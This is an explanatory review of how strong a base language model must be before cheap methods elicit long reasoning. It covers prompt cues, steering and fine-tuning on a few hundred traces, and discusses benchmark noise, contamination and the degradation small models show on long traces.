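# How strong a base model must be before cheap methods can elicit reasoning

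## What is cheap reasoning elicitation, and what would count as a threshold?

Cheap reasoning elicitation means getting a language model to reason well at length without the large training runs that usually produce reasoning models. The methods include short prompts, further training on a few hundred worked examples, and small changes to the model's internal activations while it runs. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on a set of competition mathematics problems. Forcing its responses to begin with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" raised its accuracy from 42% to 78%, although that opening contains no instruction or example. A version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

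Other models gain little from such methods, and some get worse. This suggests an elicitation threshold, a level of model strength below which a given cheap method fails to help. Where the threshold lies depends a good deal on how one defines and measures "help".

### From raw text to a reasoning model

A language model predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those predictions, and "7B" in a model's name means it has about seven billion of them. Pretraining sets the parameters by running the model over a very large body of text and correcting its predictions one token at a time. Mid-training then continues this on a smaller, more carefully selected mix. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier Allen Institute model family, describes mid-training as the introduction of specialised data in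 the late "annealing" phase of pretraining. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter instruction-following model in that family was trained on 4,575 billion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in mid-training and 1.6 billion in all later stages.

These two stages produce a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow requests. The distinction matters because several well-known demonstrations of cheap elicitation started from instruction-tuned models. It is also blurred, because mid-training mixes now often include synthetic reasoning traces, as Olmo-3-7B's did. A "base" model may therefore already have seen a lot of worked reasoning.

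A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. A long chain of thought runs to thousands of tokens and includes checking, backtracking and trying alternatives. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) evaluated two small reasoning models that averaged more than 18,000 tokens per competition problem. A reasoning trace is one such chain, recorded with its answer for use as a training example.

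Developers have two main ways of training a model to write long chains of thought. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model receives a prompt with a finished response, and training makes that response more probable. When the responses come from a stronger "teacher" model, this is called distillation. In reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts, an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable, so no worked solutions are needed. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each attempt a reward r of 1 or 0, and training maximises the expected value of r over the problems. Developers often combine SFT and RL. The reasoning version of the model described in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through SFT, then preference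 tuning (training on comparisons between better and worse responses), then RL.

None of these names implies a cost. SFT on 500 traces is cheap elicitation, while SFT on a million is an ordinary training run.

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces for every token, without changing its parameters. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations, or subtract from them, to make a behaviour more or less frequent. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that, in two distilled reasoning models tested on 50 unseen tasks, adding the relevant vector increased backtracking and expressions of uncertainty, and subtracting it reduced them. A token cue, such as the two-token opening that Wang and colleagues used, is an even lighter intervention because it does not directly change parameters or activations.

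### The benchmarks and how to read them

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Three benchmarks recur.

GSM8K is the easiest of these benchmarks. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. The test set has 1,319 problems, according to *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025).

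MATH-500 is harder. It is a subset of the MATH dataset, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. The full dataset has 12,500 high-school competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. On a sample of 20, a student who did not like mathematics got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. The language models of the time scored between 3% and 7% on the full test. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) kept 500 of the test problems, picked at random, for evaluation and moved the rest into their training data. Those 500 problems became MATH-500. Strong models now solve almost all of them, and Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* page lists GPT-5 at 99.4%. But the benchmark still separates small base models from one another,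 which is what matters here.

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is the hardest of the three. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs it for top scorers on two earlier contests. There are two exams a year, each with 15 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. The "AIME 2024" benchmark therefore has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points.

Because AIME has only thirty problems, a model with a 50% chance of solving each one would see its score vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 9 points from luck alone. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Scores were least stable on AIME and a similarly small test. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. In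 the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), one distilled 70B model ranged from 30% to 70% on AIME 2025 across repeated runs. A five-point gain or loss on AIME in a single run is therefore almost no evidence that a cheap method helps or hurts.

Scores come in two forms. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and researchers usually estimate it by averaging over many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, give the standard estimator. Draw n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute

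pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is already 78%. The difference can be just as large in practice: their code-writing model solved 28.8% of its test problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

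Pass@1 measures how often a single attempt is correct, which is what a user gets, while pass@k for large k is closer to a measure of which problems the model can solve at all. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare base models with their RL-trained versions. The RL-trained versions scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k rose into the tens and hundreds. This suggests that RL had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions that the base models could already reach.

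At large k, a model may reach a correct answer by luck. A program that picked AIME answers at random would have about a 12% chance of hitting any given one within 128 tries, and 64% within 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind the correct answers on the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model could solve. They found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems. The corresponding figure for AIME was five out of six, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

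### Eliciting versus teaching

Eliciting an ability means making something the model can already do easier to reach, while teaching adds an ability it lacked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) draws this distinction and points out that a latent ability may need very little data and computation to elicit, so people with limited resources could do it. It also notes that accuracy can rise with more data in either case, so a rising score alone does not show whether training elicited an ability or taught it.

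The training method also doesn't settle whether a capability was elicited or created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced alone, while RL that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviour it already had. The claim about demonstrations fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distilled models often solved problems their base models could not.

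*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studies models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. This artificial setup is the cleanest case of elicitation because the abilities are known to be present. Fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations often restored them without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted domain. However, a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to recover than one that pretraining only partly developed.

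In natural cases, the difference between eliciting reasoning and teaching it is a matter of degree. A language model gives at least some probability to nearly any text, including a perfect solution to a problem far beyond its ability, and even random tokens would produce that solution given an astronomical number of samples. What matters is coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to good answers and good reasoning. A small intervention can plausibly elicit reasoning when coverage is substantial. If coverage is negligible, apparent elicitation must be teaching, and a few hundred examples give the model little to learn from.

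The idea that a little training might be enough goes back to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 selected prompts and responses, about 750,000 tokens, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. But the judges were rating answers to everyday requests, and a model can learn to sound like a good assistant without getting any better at a ten-step proof. The LIMO hypothesis of 2025 made the corresponding claim for reasoning.

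Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, point out that the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Supporters could therefore cite small datasets, small parameter changes or clever prompts as evidence without showing that these supported the same claim. Critics took the hypothesis to predict that performance would level off after a little fine-tuning, and showed that on many tasks it keeps improving. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given level of performance on a task. They decline to set a program length and score that would together count as "superficial", because they see no principled way to choose them.

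### Three meanings of "threshold"

The same difficulty affects thresholds. Suppose someone applies one cheap method to four base models of increasing size, and also gives each model full reasoning training. The scores below are invented percentages on a single benchmark.

| Model size | Base model | After cheap method | Fully trained reasoner | Change (points) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
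| 1.5B | 10 | 6 | 30 | −4 | −20% |
| 7B | 30 | 42 | 70 | +12 | 30% |
| 14B | 45 | 60 | 80 | +15 | 43% |
| 32B | 55 | 80 | 85 | +25 | 83% |

The last column is the change divided by the gap between the base model and the fully trained one. For the 7B model, that is 12 / 40, or 30%.

This table supports three different thresholds. The method turns from harmful to helpful somewhere between 1.5B and 7B. If a user needs a result of at least 60%, the smallest model that qualifies is 14B. If the method must close three quarters of the gap to count as a substitute for full training, only the 32B model qualifies. The claims "the method works from 7B upwards" and "it needs 32B" could therefore describe the same data.

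The order can also vary. If a small model goes from 20% to 29%, and full training would take it only to 30%, it has recovered 90% of the gap but is still wrong most of the time.

Each measure has weaknesses. Finding where a method stops hurting and starts helping means measuring small differences around zero, where AIME is least reliable. The result also depends on how fairly the base model is tested. Yue and colleagues observe that base models often give unformatted or nonsensical responses when the prompt contains no examples, so a method can look helpful just by tidying the output. The threshold for usefulness depends on what the user needs, and some models reach it without help. Qwen3-14B, the other model in the main token-cue experiments, scored 72% on MATH-500 without a cue.

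The share of the gap recovered depends on the reference model. The cue on Olmo-3-7B recovered 109% of the gap because it reached 78%, while RL reached 75%. Against a hypothetical reasoner scoring 95%, the same improvement would be 68% of the gap. The measure also becomes unstable when the gap is small, because a few points of noise then make up much of the denominator.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) steered base models towards the behaviour of their reasoning-trained versions. Steering recovered about 76% of the gap on average where the reasoning version came from RL, and 11% where it came from distillation. Among the distilled pairs, the two smallest recovered essentially nothing, while the 14B and 32B pairs recovered about 15% to 20%. Steering therefore helps those larger models but is far from replacing training.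 The method also requires running the reasoning-trained model alongside the base model to decide when to steer, so it is not cheap in the everyday sense. It measures what the base model can do when steered well, which is normally more than a fixed prompt or a single vector would elicit.

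## Which models improve after training on a few hundred curated examples?

The clearest case is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained it on 800 worked mathematics problems, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.5% to 63.3%. Other teams also got large gains from this model with about 1,000 examples. There is less evidence for smaller models and other model families, and much of it is less favourable.

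The LIMO ("less is more") hypothesis holds that a few well-chosen demonstrations can produce sophisticated reasoning in a model if the model acquired the relevant knowledge during pretraining and the demonstrations lay out the reasoning in enough detail to serve as templates. Ye and colleagues argue that the threshold for eliciting reasoning depends on these two conditions, not on how complex the task is.

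The first condition is hard to test as stated because there is no agreed measure of whether a model's knowledge of a domain is complete. Researchers can explain any failure afterwards by saying that the model lacked some knowledge.

### How the 800 examples were chosen

Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They removed every problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved within four attempts. They then ran a stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 32 times on each remaining problem and kept only the 2,125 problems it solved one to three times. The training problems were therefore close to the limit of what a good reasoning model of the same size could solve.

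Three reasoning models generated several solutions to each problem, and Ye and colleagues scored the solutions with a simple formula. Length made up 30% of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" 25%, and connectives such as "therefore" 25%. They adjusted the word counts for length, kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem, and then selected the 800 problem-solution pairs with the highest scores. The formula mostly measures style, since a long solution full of "perhaps" and "check" scores well even if its ideas are poor.

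Training was ordinary SFT on all the model's parameters. It ran for 15 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 64 examples, about 190 parameter updates in total.

These details come from the conference version of the paper. The first version used 817 examples, chosen by a less formal mix of rules and model judgements, and reported 57.1% on AIME 2024. It averaged 16 attempts per problem, while the conference version averaged four. With four attempts at each of 30 problems, chance alone can give the score a standard deviation of up to 4.6 points. The conference version's six-point improvement is therefore weak evidence that its selection of examples was better.

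The first version also tested what makes an example useful. For the same 500 problems, training on the best traces gave scores about 15 points higher on AIME and 12 points higher on MATH-500 than training on the worst. In a separate test that used only R1's solutions, choosing harder problems raised the AIME score by 16 points, to 51.5%, though training on the easier problems also took the model well above its starting score.

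### How much curation matters

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on the same model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and dropped those that the 7B or 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct could solve. From the rest they drew 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. After 26 minutes of training on 16 GPUs, the model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and its MATH-500 score from 84.0% to 92.6%. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, rose about eight points to 56.6%.

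The two papers report starting scores ten points apart for the same unmodified model (16.5% and 26.7%). Muennighoff and colleagues made one attempt per problem, so their figure is noisier. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later tested all these models with eight attempts per problem and measured 14.6% for the starting model, 53.8% for LIMO and 35.8% for s1. The LIMO result is close to the 57.1% in the first version of the LIMO paper. The s1 result is much lower than the published one, and Sun and colleagues suggest that a single lucky run may have inflated the original. Even so, both datasets improved the model by more than 20 points in an independent test, which is too much to attribute to noise.

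The need for careful selection of examples is less clear. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on 1,000 questions drawn at random from their pool gave 36.7% on AIME, against 50.0% for the selected ones. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the selected set ran from −13 to +20 points. Sun and colleagues found almost no benefit from selection when they used traces from DeepSeek R1. Examples spread evenly over the branches of mathematics gave 55.7%, and examples resembling the AIME problems gave 56.0%.

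The source of the traces seems to matter more. Muennighoff and colleagues kept their 1,000 questions and replaced the Gemini traces with ones from R1. The resulting model, s1.1, scored 56.3% in Sun and colleagues' tests, about 20 points above s1. Correct answers were not essential, since only 53.6% of the original s1 traces were correct according to a grading model.

Several hundred good traces seem to provide most of the improvement, and larger sets still add to it. Ye and colleagues also claim that a small curated set beats a much larger one, because the same starting model reached only 50.2% on AIME when they trained it on 114,000 R1 traces from OpenThoughts, a public dataset. However, OpenThinker-32B, a public model trained from the same starting point on 114,000 traces, scored 64.2% in Sun and colleagues' tests, ten points above LIMO.

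How few examples are enough? With 400, Ye and colleagues' model already reached 57.5%. Sun and colleagues varied the number directly:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 8.3 |
| 200 | 31.3 |
| 500 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 59.6 |
| 10,000 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 63.8 |

Sun and colleagues made only five passes through each set, in batches of 32, so the model trained on 100 examples received about 16 updates. It may have needed more training on the same examples rather than a larger set, so this table does not establish that the minimum is between 100 and 200 examples.

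### Smaller, older and different models

Ye and colleagues also trained other Qwen models on the LIMO data. The results below are AIME 2024 scores from the conference version of the paper.

| Starting model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | not given | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | not given | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | not given | 68.3 |

Scores after training rose steeply with model size, but without starting scores, it is impossible to tell whether training helped or harmed the 3B model or Qwen1.5. The 3B model scored 2.5% on AIME, or three correct answers in 120 attempts, which is clearly too low to be useful. Other experiments have found that scores fell after training in models of 3B and below. Of the three thresholds described earlier, the size comparison helps locate only the one at which the result becomes useful. It doesn't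 show where the method starts to help or how much of the gap to full reasoning training each model closed.

The 32B and 72B models differ by only six correct answers in 120 and scored about the same on MATH-500. Models this strong score near the maximum on MATH-500, so it could fail to show a real difference. The benefit may level off around 32B, but these results don't establish that.

*Sky-T1*, a January 2025 report from the NovaSky team at UC Berkeley, also found that size mattered. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% to 43.3%. The 7B and 14B models improved only modestly, and models below 32B often produced repetitive text. But the only score reported for a smaller model is on a coding benchmark, where a 14B model specialised in code went from 42.6% to 46.3% after training on programming problems. At 32B,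 adding coding data to the mathematics problems cut the AIME score to 36.7% until the team added harder problems of both kinds. The weak 14B result may therefore be partly due to the data as well as the model's size.

In February 2025, the software company Red Hat tried the LIMO data on three other models. Llama and Granite, IBM's model family, didn't improve much, but Microsoft's Phi-4 improved significantly. Red Hat's post gives no scores, so this evidence is anecdotal. Still, Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, so its improvement counts against any claim that the method needs 32 billion.

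Red Hat also had Phi-4 solve the LIMO problems itself, using a search method with up to 512 parallel attempts, and it solved about half. Training Phi-4 on its own correct solutions left its AIME performance roughly unchanged. The LIMO solutions were two to three times longer than Phi-4's, which fits the other evidence that gains from training depend more on the traces than on the questions.

### Is pretrained knowledge the explanation?

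The comparison between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 is the main evidence for the first condition of the LIMO hypothesis. According to Ye and colleagues, the two 32B models have the same architecture, but Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data, particularly in mathematics and code. After identical training on the LIMO examples, Qwen2.5 scored 54 points higher on AIME. Because the models are the same size, something about their earlier training must explain the gap.

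The inference from there to "knowledge" is much weaker. Better mathematical data contains more theorems and techniques, but also more worked solutions and examples of people checking their work or abandoning a bad approach. A model could know all the mathematics that AIME requires and still have had little practice at using it over a long derivation. Muennighoff and colleagues emphasise practice, suggesting that the model saw large amounts of reasoning in pretraining and that the 1,000 examples activated an ability it already had. The comparison of Qwen generations supports the knowledge and practice explanations equally well.

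The two starting models differed in instruction tuning as well as pretraining, since Alibaba tuned them separately as "Chat" and "Instruct" models. Instruction tuning can include a great deal of worked mathematics, so part of what the LIMO examples brought out may have come from this later stage. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes the s1 result as revealing reasoning ability latent in pretrained weights. But s1 also started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the experiment doesn't show whether that ability came from pretraining or instruction tuning.

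An instruction-tuned model already answers questions in a sensible format, so better formatting is unlikely to account for a gain of more than 40 points.

A cleaner test would be to measure knowledge and starting accuracy separately in several base models, then train them all on the same traces. If the LIMO hypothesis is right, models with equal knowledge should benefit about equally, even if their earlier training data contained different amounts of long reasoning.

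### Had Qwen2.5 already seen the test problems?

If Qwen2.5's pretraining data included benchmark problems and their solutions, fine-tuning might work partly by helping the model recall them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the first 60% of a problem's text and checking whether they could reproduce the rest exactly.

| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
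|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

A model is unlikely to complete so many problems word for word unless it has seen them before. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. The pattern disappears on AIME 2025, which took place after the release of Qwen2.5. These models have about 7 billion parameters, but a 32B model trained on similar text would probably have memorized at least as much.

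The implications for performance gains are more disputed. Wu and colleagues studied the odd finding that RL with random rewards improves Qwen2.5's mathematics scores. They found that this training helped on MATH-500 but gave no reliable improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems, and concluded that it was helping the model retrieve memorised answers. They reject the explanation in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), which attributed the gains to reasoning habits that Qwen already had, such as working through problems in code. Neither account directly concerns SFT on long traces.

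AIME 2025 is the best available check on LIMO and s1. In an appendix, Muennighoff and colleagues list scores of 44.6% for LIMO, 50.0% for s1.1 and 26.7% for the original s1. They give no score for the starting model, but Sun and colleagues found that it could solve only one of the 30 problems more than half the time. So the improvement is still large on problems that Qwen2.5 can't have memorised. LIMO scored about 12 points lower than on the 2024 exam, but DeepSeek R1 also dropped by about 10, which suggests that the 2025 exam was harder. LIMO's training also raised the score from 56.7% to 76.2% on a new set of elementary problems in Chinese that Ye and colleagues created.

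Contamination is a bigger problem for comparisons between models. Qwen1.5 came out in February 2024, at about the time of that year's AIME, and Qwen2.5 followed in September. Qwen2.5's training data is therefore much more likely to include the exam, which could explain some of the 54-point difference between the two generations. Contamination is unlikely to explain most of the difference, given how well LIMO does on AIME 2025, but running the Qwen1.5 comparison on that newer exam would take little compute and give a more reliable estimate.

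### What stays unsolved at 32B

An average score doesn't show which problems a model can solve after training on a few hundred examples. Sun and colleagues divided the 30 problems of AIME 2024 into four levels of difficulty, based on how various models did on them. The table gives each model's average accuracy (%) at each level. All of these models except R1 started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

| Model | Reasoning examples | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
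|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 72 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| LIMO | about 800 | 100 | 88 | 28 | 0 |
| s1.1 | 1,000 | 100 | 91 | 31 | 0 |
| OpenThinker | 114,000 | 100 | 95 | 48 | 0 |
| OpenThinker2 | about 1 million | 100 | 98 | 65 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | – | 100 | 99 | 78 | 9 |

Small-scale training helps most on the medium-level problems. This finding is partly circular, because Sun and colleagues defined that level as the problems that models like LIMO usually solve. But their own models, which they didn't use to define the level, show the same pattern. Training on 1,000 R1 traces from mixed branches of mathematics gave 93% on the medium problems and 28% on the hard ones. Traces from a single branch, such as algebra or geometry, worked nearly as well on the medium problems.

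On the hard problems, the trained models often take the right approach but get a step wrong. A solution with several steps succeeds only if every step does, so if the steps are independent, its chance of success is the product of their individual chances. Sun and colleagues split one geometry problem into four parts. LIMO solved the first three parts 100%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the time, but the last only 25%. The product is about 19%, and LIMO solved the whole problem in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained with extensive RL, solved it in six of eight.

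Repeated attempts close much of the gap between LIMO and R1. In eight tries per problem, LIMO solved about 88% of the exam at least once, and R1 solved 90%. The starting model, before training on the examples, solved only 33%. Its low score complicates the idea that the examples merely brought out solutions it was already close to producing, because it did not find most of those solutions in eight attempts. More attempts might have uncovered many of them, as they did for Yue and colleagues' base models, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

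More training examples made no difference on the four extremely hard problems. Some of these need an unusual approach. One asks for the probability that a randomly coloured octagon can be rotated so that its blue corners land where red ones had been. Counting cases by the number of blue corners works well, but R1 kept trying inclusion–exclusion, a standard technique that makes the problem much harder. Models trained on R1's traces are likely to learn to do the same.

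These results suggest that the threshold depends on task complexity. Sun and colleagues chose AIME because it requires little beyond high-school mathematics, so the medium and hard problems differ much less in the knowledge they require than in how often models solve them. A model can know enough mathematics to solve a five-step problem after training on a few hundred examples and still fail on a ten-step problem that uses the same mathematics.

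### Tests on base models in 2026

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and started from actual base versions. It fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied how many different examples those updates covered. Scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

| Base model | 51,200 examples, once (%) | 400 examples, 128 times (%) | Best combination (%) |
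|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B | 17.2 | 38.4 | 38.9 (800 examples) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0 | 30.4 | 37.6 (3,200 examples) |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 12.4 | 29.1 (6,400 examples) |

Repeating 400 examples beat a single pass through 51,200 in all three models, by a wide margin in the two larger ones. Olmo3-7B got almost all the improvement it could from 400 examples, which suggests that a base model well below 32B can benefit from a very small dataset. The result also supports the suspicion that Sun and colleagues' 100-example run failed partly because it was so short. Qwen3-4B did far better with more examples and fewer repetitions, but 128 passes may be too many for it, since it memorised its training data sooner than the larger models and then got worse.

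Much of the improvement came from learning to finish responses. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its responses within the 30,000-token limit after one pass through the large dataset, but about 89% after 32 passes through a smaller one. The single-pass model scored 11.5% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Failing to finish is the formatting problem that instruction-tuned starting models mostly avoid, and it makes the gains a poor measure of how much better the model reasons.

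Other results from the same experiments are easier to explain as elicitation than as teaching. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on 400 traces that all ended in a wrong answer, and it scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% after training on 400 correct traces. When they instead used 200 traces from Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a tenth of Olmo's size, Olmo averaged 21.6% over the three benchmarks, only three points less than with 200 traces from an 8B teacher. A teacher that small is unlikely to have had much mathematics to pass on. With more data, the stronger teacher's traces produced much better results, so trace quality does eventually matter.

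Kopiczko and colleagues offer elicitation as one interpretation but say they have not found the mechanism. Their main results compare training schedules with one another, not with the base models, so they don't show how much each model improved. Olmo3-7B's strong response to 400 examples may depend on the reasoning traces in its mid-training data, so a 7B model trained without such traces could respond quite differently.

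## Why do small models often get worse when trained on long reasoning traces?

The datasets that improved Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct can make a smaller model worse. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained Phi-4-Mini, Microsoft's 3.8B model, on the LIMO and s1 examples, and its scores fell on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training (%) | After LIMO (%) | After s1 (%) |
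|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| MATH-500 | 71.8 | 57.8 | 47.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.9 | 24.8 | 26.3 |

The changes on AIME are too small to mean much. But the losses of 14 and 25 points on MATH-500 are too large to be noise, and both GPQA scores after training are about what guessing would give. Phi-4-Mini had room to improve, since it reached 94.6% on MATH-500 after far heavier training.

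The most likely explanation is that a model picks up the style of long reasoning before it learns to reason well at length. Its responses get much longer, and it makes mistakes along the way or never reaches an answer. Larger models usually get past this stage with more training, but the smallest models often don't.

### Long traces against short ones

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) compares how well ten instruction-tuned student models learned from long and short traces. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote the long traces for the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote the short ones. Li and colleagues kept only the problems that both teachers had solved, so every student saw correct answers to the same questions. They trained each student for two epochs on one kind of trace or the other, then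 averaged its accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks: MATH, GSM8K, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench.

| Student | Long traces (%) | Short traces (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
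| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

Li and colleagues call this pattern the small model learnability gap. The losses at 0.5B and 1.5B are convincing because both Qwen models scored 6 to 11 points lower with long traces on MATH and GSM8K, which are large tests. The size at which long traces start to help is much less certain, and could be anywhere from about 3B to somewhere above 7B. Each student gave one answer per problem, so a single AIME problem moves the five-benchmark average by two thirds of a point. Two AIME problems account for most of the 7B model's advantage with long traces and nearly half of the 3B model's deficit.

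The gap also compares two kinds of training with each other, not with the student before training. A negative gap shows that short traces worked better than long ones, but not that long traces made the student worse or that short ones improved it.

A similar comparison of teacher sizes gave weaker results. The 0.5B Qwen student scored 3.5 points lower after learning from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from the 3B model of the same family, while the 7B student scored 6.6 points higher. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with Gemma and Llama teachers, the differences for students of 3B and below were mostly under two points and went in both directions. Very small students may learn more from small teachers, but the evidence that this holds generally is weak.

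Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a mathematics specialist, had a much smaller long-trace gap than the general model of the same size. Li and colleagues suspect that small models lack the domain knowledge to follow long traces. That may be right, but a specialist has also had more practice at solving problems, so this comparison is ambiguous in the same way as the one between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5. They also found that small base models have a larger gap than their instruction-tuned versions, which is harder to explain by knowledge alone. Instruction tuning probably teaches a model little new mathematics, but it does provide practice at writing complete solutions.

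### Does more training repair the damage?

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine instruction-tuned models, from 0.5B to 14B parameters, on between 8,000 and 220,000 long reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. They sampled several answers to each problem in AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, and compared each model's average accuracy with its accuracy before this training.

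Accuracy fell across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families after training on 8,000 long reasoning traces. Gemma 3 1B's accuracy dropped to about a quarter of its original level, and even Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's went from 50% to 45%. Luo and colleagues call this long chain-of-thought degradation.

Accuracy rose again with more traces, and larger models recovered sooner. The 14B model was well above its starting score after 16,000 traces and reached 66% with 32,000. Qwen2.5-1.5B needed 32,000 traces to slightly exceed its starting score. Even with all 220,000 traces, two models finished below their starting scores. Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 14% to 11%, and Gemma 3 1B fell from 24% to 15%.

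The damage can also carry over into reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues ran RL on the three smallest Qwen models after no SFT, SFT on 8,000 traces, or SFT on 128,000 traces. The models trained on 8,000 traces scored below those with no SFT throughout RL, while those trained on 128,000 improved fastest and finished highest. Even the 0.5B model, which after 128,000 traces was still below its original score when RL began, finished 13% above the version trained with RL alone. A model that scores worse after SFT may therefore still be a better starting point for RL than one without SFT, if it was trained on enough traces.

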